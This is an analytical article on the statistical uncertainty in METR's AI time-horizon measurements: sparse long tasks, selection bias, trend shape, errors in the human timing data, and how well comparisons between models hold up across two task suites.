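Nguyen and Fithian list several earlier criticisms, including one by the blogger shash42. *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025) pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, where most leading models' horizons fell in 2025. One run on each of 14 tasks with a 50% pass rate gives a standard error of 13 percentage points. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, an error of that size moves the 50% point by a factor of about 2.5.

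METR's intervals were narrower than this implies because its curve also uses results from shorter and longer tasks. This extra precision is justified if the curve has the right shape, and the March analysis shows how much the estimate depends on that shape. METR responded to the shortage of tasks mainly by adding more, and the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed. But models then reached tasks of eight hours or more, which were similarly scarce.

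The way METR chooses tasks is another possible source of bias. In its January statement, METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. METR tries to keep them equally fair to models and people but acknowledges that selection bias is possible. If new long tasks tend to target current models' weaknesses, measured horizons will be too low at first and will rise too quickly as developers fix those weaknesses.

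Jonas Moss argued on the forum LessWrong in February 2026 that METR's data can't distinguish between different growth trajectories. A small calculation shows why. On the new suite, horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Steady doubling every 150 days would produce about this rise, but so would accelerating growth in which the doubling time falls from 225 days to about 112. The two paths never differ by more than a factor of 1.5 over those years, which is less than the uncertainty in a single horizon. By November 2026, steady doubling gives a horizon of 29 hours and accelerating growth gives 62 hours. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, a working week, lies between them.

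METR replies that an exponential trend fitted the models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That comparison rules out some extreme shapes but not a gradual acceleration. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because growth shows no sign of slowing yet. It adds that fits to the early part of such a curve can give very different end points, which supports Moss's point about forecasts.

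According to the January statement, the paper's most important results include the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the date when horizons would reach a month of work (167 hours). A straight extrapolation put that date in 2030. Starting from a horizon of one working week in November 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months would reach a month of work in mid-2027. The long-run trend has therefore predicted the direction of progress well but its timing poorly.

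### Minutes 2 to 30

The standard method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. In their October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. The resulting curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take a person longer are hardly more difficult for a model.

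Equal steps on METR's chart therefore don't always mean equal progress. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested two versions of their method on task families left out of the fit. The first only lets the line bend, while the second also estimates a separate difficulty for each task and allows for correlation within families and between runs. Both predicted results better than METR's best curve, the one with a common steepness, on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 period. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

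For the strongest systems, the new curves almost coincide with the old one, so the refit doesn't change the debate over Opus 4.6. The overall pattern of progress also stays the same. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the systems' estimated abilities, rescaled but not converted to human time, and the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's method may in effect measure ability well but assign it slightly wrong times in the middle of the range.

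The finding is more worrying for the newest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than 30 hours, the limit of the data they used. If week-long tasks are mostly bundles of smaller ones, as Cotra suggests, difficulty could plausibly flatten there, and time horizons would then rise quickly without models improving much.

### Whose hours?

The human times also depend on who was measured. METR's contractors were skilled but did not know the code beforehand, and according to the January statement, top engineers would be faster. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human data in more detail in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post of 29 November. The standard method treats each human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. ErnestScribbler found that carrying the uncertainty in the times through to the horizons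 widened the horizons' intervals by 14%.

An error shared by all the human times matters much more than random errors in them. If METR's contractors were all faster or slower than the intended professional by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for unrelated reasons. Counting them raises horizons by 28 to 47%, because a failure suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times imply. For Opus 4.6, this increase would cancel more than half of the reduction from random errors in the human times. It is therefore unclear whether the human times bias horizons upward or downward overall.

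Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, as one would expect from a shared error. If every task really takes twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same.

An error in measured task times that grows with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test one such error, which would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Suppose the tasks that took these people eight hours would take a typical professional 16, while the times for eight-minute tasks were right. The measured rise from 8 minutes to 8 hours would then really be a rise to 16 hours, or 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9, and the true doubling time would be about 15% shorter than the measured one. If researchers overestimate the length of the longest tasks, the true doubling time is longer than the measured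 one.

### Do the errors cancel between models?

In its January statement, METR cautiously defended comparisons between models, saying that the error bars on a comparison are "a bit smaller" because the models' results are correlated. As with paired tests, an unusually easy or hard suite should shift both models' horizons together and leave their ratio about right.

How much cancels depends on the correlation, r, between the errors in the two logarithmic horizons. If both are equally uncertain,

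error in the ratio = error in one horizon × √(2(1 − r))

The ratio is as uncertain as a single horizon when the correlation r is 0.5, and its error is less than half as large when r is 0.9. Readers can't assume that r is high, but METR's change of task suite in January 2026 provides a rough test, because METR re-estimated the same models with different tasks.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
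|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

For the five models from 2025, a typical horizon changed by about 28%, and the ratio between a typical pair changed by about 23%. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the models' errors, so "a bit smaller" is a fair description of the uncertainty in the ratios. If the errors had cancelled, all the horizons would have changed by about the same percentage, but Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 2.1 times to 1.5 times. The test probably understates the uncertainty in both the horizons and the ratios because the suites share 155 tasks.

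In comparisons between models from different periods, the errors added up instead. The older models' horizons fell while the newer models' rose, and the ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to the first GPT-4's grew from 54 to 91. Horizon estimates for models of very different ability depend mostly on different tasks, so a change in the long tasks affects the stronger model's estimate and barely changes the weaker model's.

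The software used to run the evaluations is another source of error. METR ran five models on the old suite in two evaluation systems. From the first system to the second, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, so the ratio between them changed from 1.3 to 2.1 on the same tasks. Chance variation between runs accounts for some of this, but o3 did significantly better in the first system in a paired test.

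Testing two models on the same tasks cancels error in their comparison only where both models respond to those tasks in the same way. The RE-Bench tasks show this limit most clearly. Leaving out these published tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% and most other models' by far less, so its lead over them shrank by almost as much. The comparison depends entirely on the tasks that separate the models, and very few of METR's longest tasks do.

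The trend is more certain than these comparisons, mainly because it covers such a long range. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, horizons on the new suite doubled about 6.5 times. Even if each end were independently uncertain by a factor of 2 (one doubling), the total would be uncertain by about 1.4 doublings, or 22% of the total. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is about that wide, at 107 to 161 days around an estimate of 131. The old suite gave 165 days, with an interval from 129 to 211. Changing the tasks thus moved the trend more than any of ErnestScribbler's corrections to the human times did, but even the slowest rate in these intervals is a doubling every seven months.

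The evidence that growth has sped up is weaker. Since 2024, the doubling time has been 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one, both shorter than the doubling times since 2023. Overestimated human times for long tasks are unlikely to explain all of this speedup. Over the 18 months between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, doubling every 89 days instead of every 131 produces about 4 times as much growth, so the estimates for the longest tasks would have to be about four times too high on average. But the two suites share most of their tasks, and METR published no confidence interval for either post-2024 doubling time.
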